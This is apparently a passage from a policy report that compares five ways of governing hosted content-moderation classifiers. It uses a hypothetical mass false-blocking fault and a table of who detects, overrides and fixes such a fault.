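Each of the 40 applications receives 10,000 messages an hour and normally blocks about 100. The fault adds ten wrong blocks an hour to each. A single deployer would probably not notice such a small rise, just as a provider may miss one in the first stage of a release. Across all 40 applications, the total rises from 4,000 to 4,400 blocks an hour, and it usually varies by chance by only about 60. A hosted provider that compared the total with other Friday nights could therefore spot the fault within an hour. If nobody looked until nine on Monday morning, the 40 applications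 would have wrongly blocked 23,600 messages by then.

The table assumes that each arrangement works as intended.

| Arrangement | Who notices | Who can override | How soon it is fixed | Who hears about it | Cost to a small deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | A member whose users complain | Each member, in its own application | When the company responsible reviews the complaint, perhaps on Monday | Other members | Transparency reports, appeals and other membership duties |
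| Public supervision | The provider, if it monitors wrong verdicts as well as outages | The provider; deployers if their contracts and software allow it | Within hours, if the provider has a tested emergency plan | The regulator and deployers, if the fault counts as a major incident | Staff time for a register and a backup plan |
| Independent testing | The tester before release, or possibly nobody until the next test | Nobody through the tests themselves | Before release, or after the next test | Anyone who reads the results | Almost nothing if the results are free |
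| Self-run classifier | The deployer, from complaints or its own records | The deployer | Minutes after someone looks, but separately in each application | Nobody else, unless the deployer reports it | Hardware, and someone to write and test the policy |
| Three providers with majority voting | The deployer's software, if it records disagreements | The other two providers' verdicts, automatically | At once for users, if the other two are right | Nobody else, unless the deployer reports it | Up to three fees, more integration work and less privacy |

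Majority voting is the only arrangement here that protects users from a new fault when no one is available to fix it. But it can also hide the fault, because users who never see a refusal have no reason to complain. The provider may then go on wrongly flagging the phrase for customers who use no other service. A deployer that uses voting should therefore report disagreements between services to the providers, without users' names.

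By contrast, deployers that run their own classifiers can act quickly, but nobody sees the combined figures that would reveal the fault, and one deployer's fix does not help the other 39. A shared channel for reporting mistakes, such as the community that ROOST set up, would help if deployers used it.

None of the five approaches guarantees that the person with the painful leg will get an explanation. The deployer is the only company in direct contact with that person, so it has to tell them that an automatic check blocked the message and offer a way to ask for a review.

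Small deployers that can afford only one hosted provider can still prepare for such a night by keeping a short list of phrases that override the provider's verdict in low-risk categories, and letting whoever is on call add to it. An attacker could slip a listed phrase into a real threat, so a match should send the message to a second check instead of letting it through. The exception for "shooting pain" should apply only to the violence category, leaving the checks for CSAM and self-harm unchanged.
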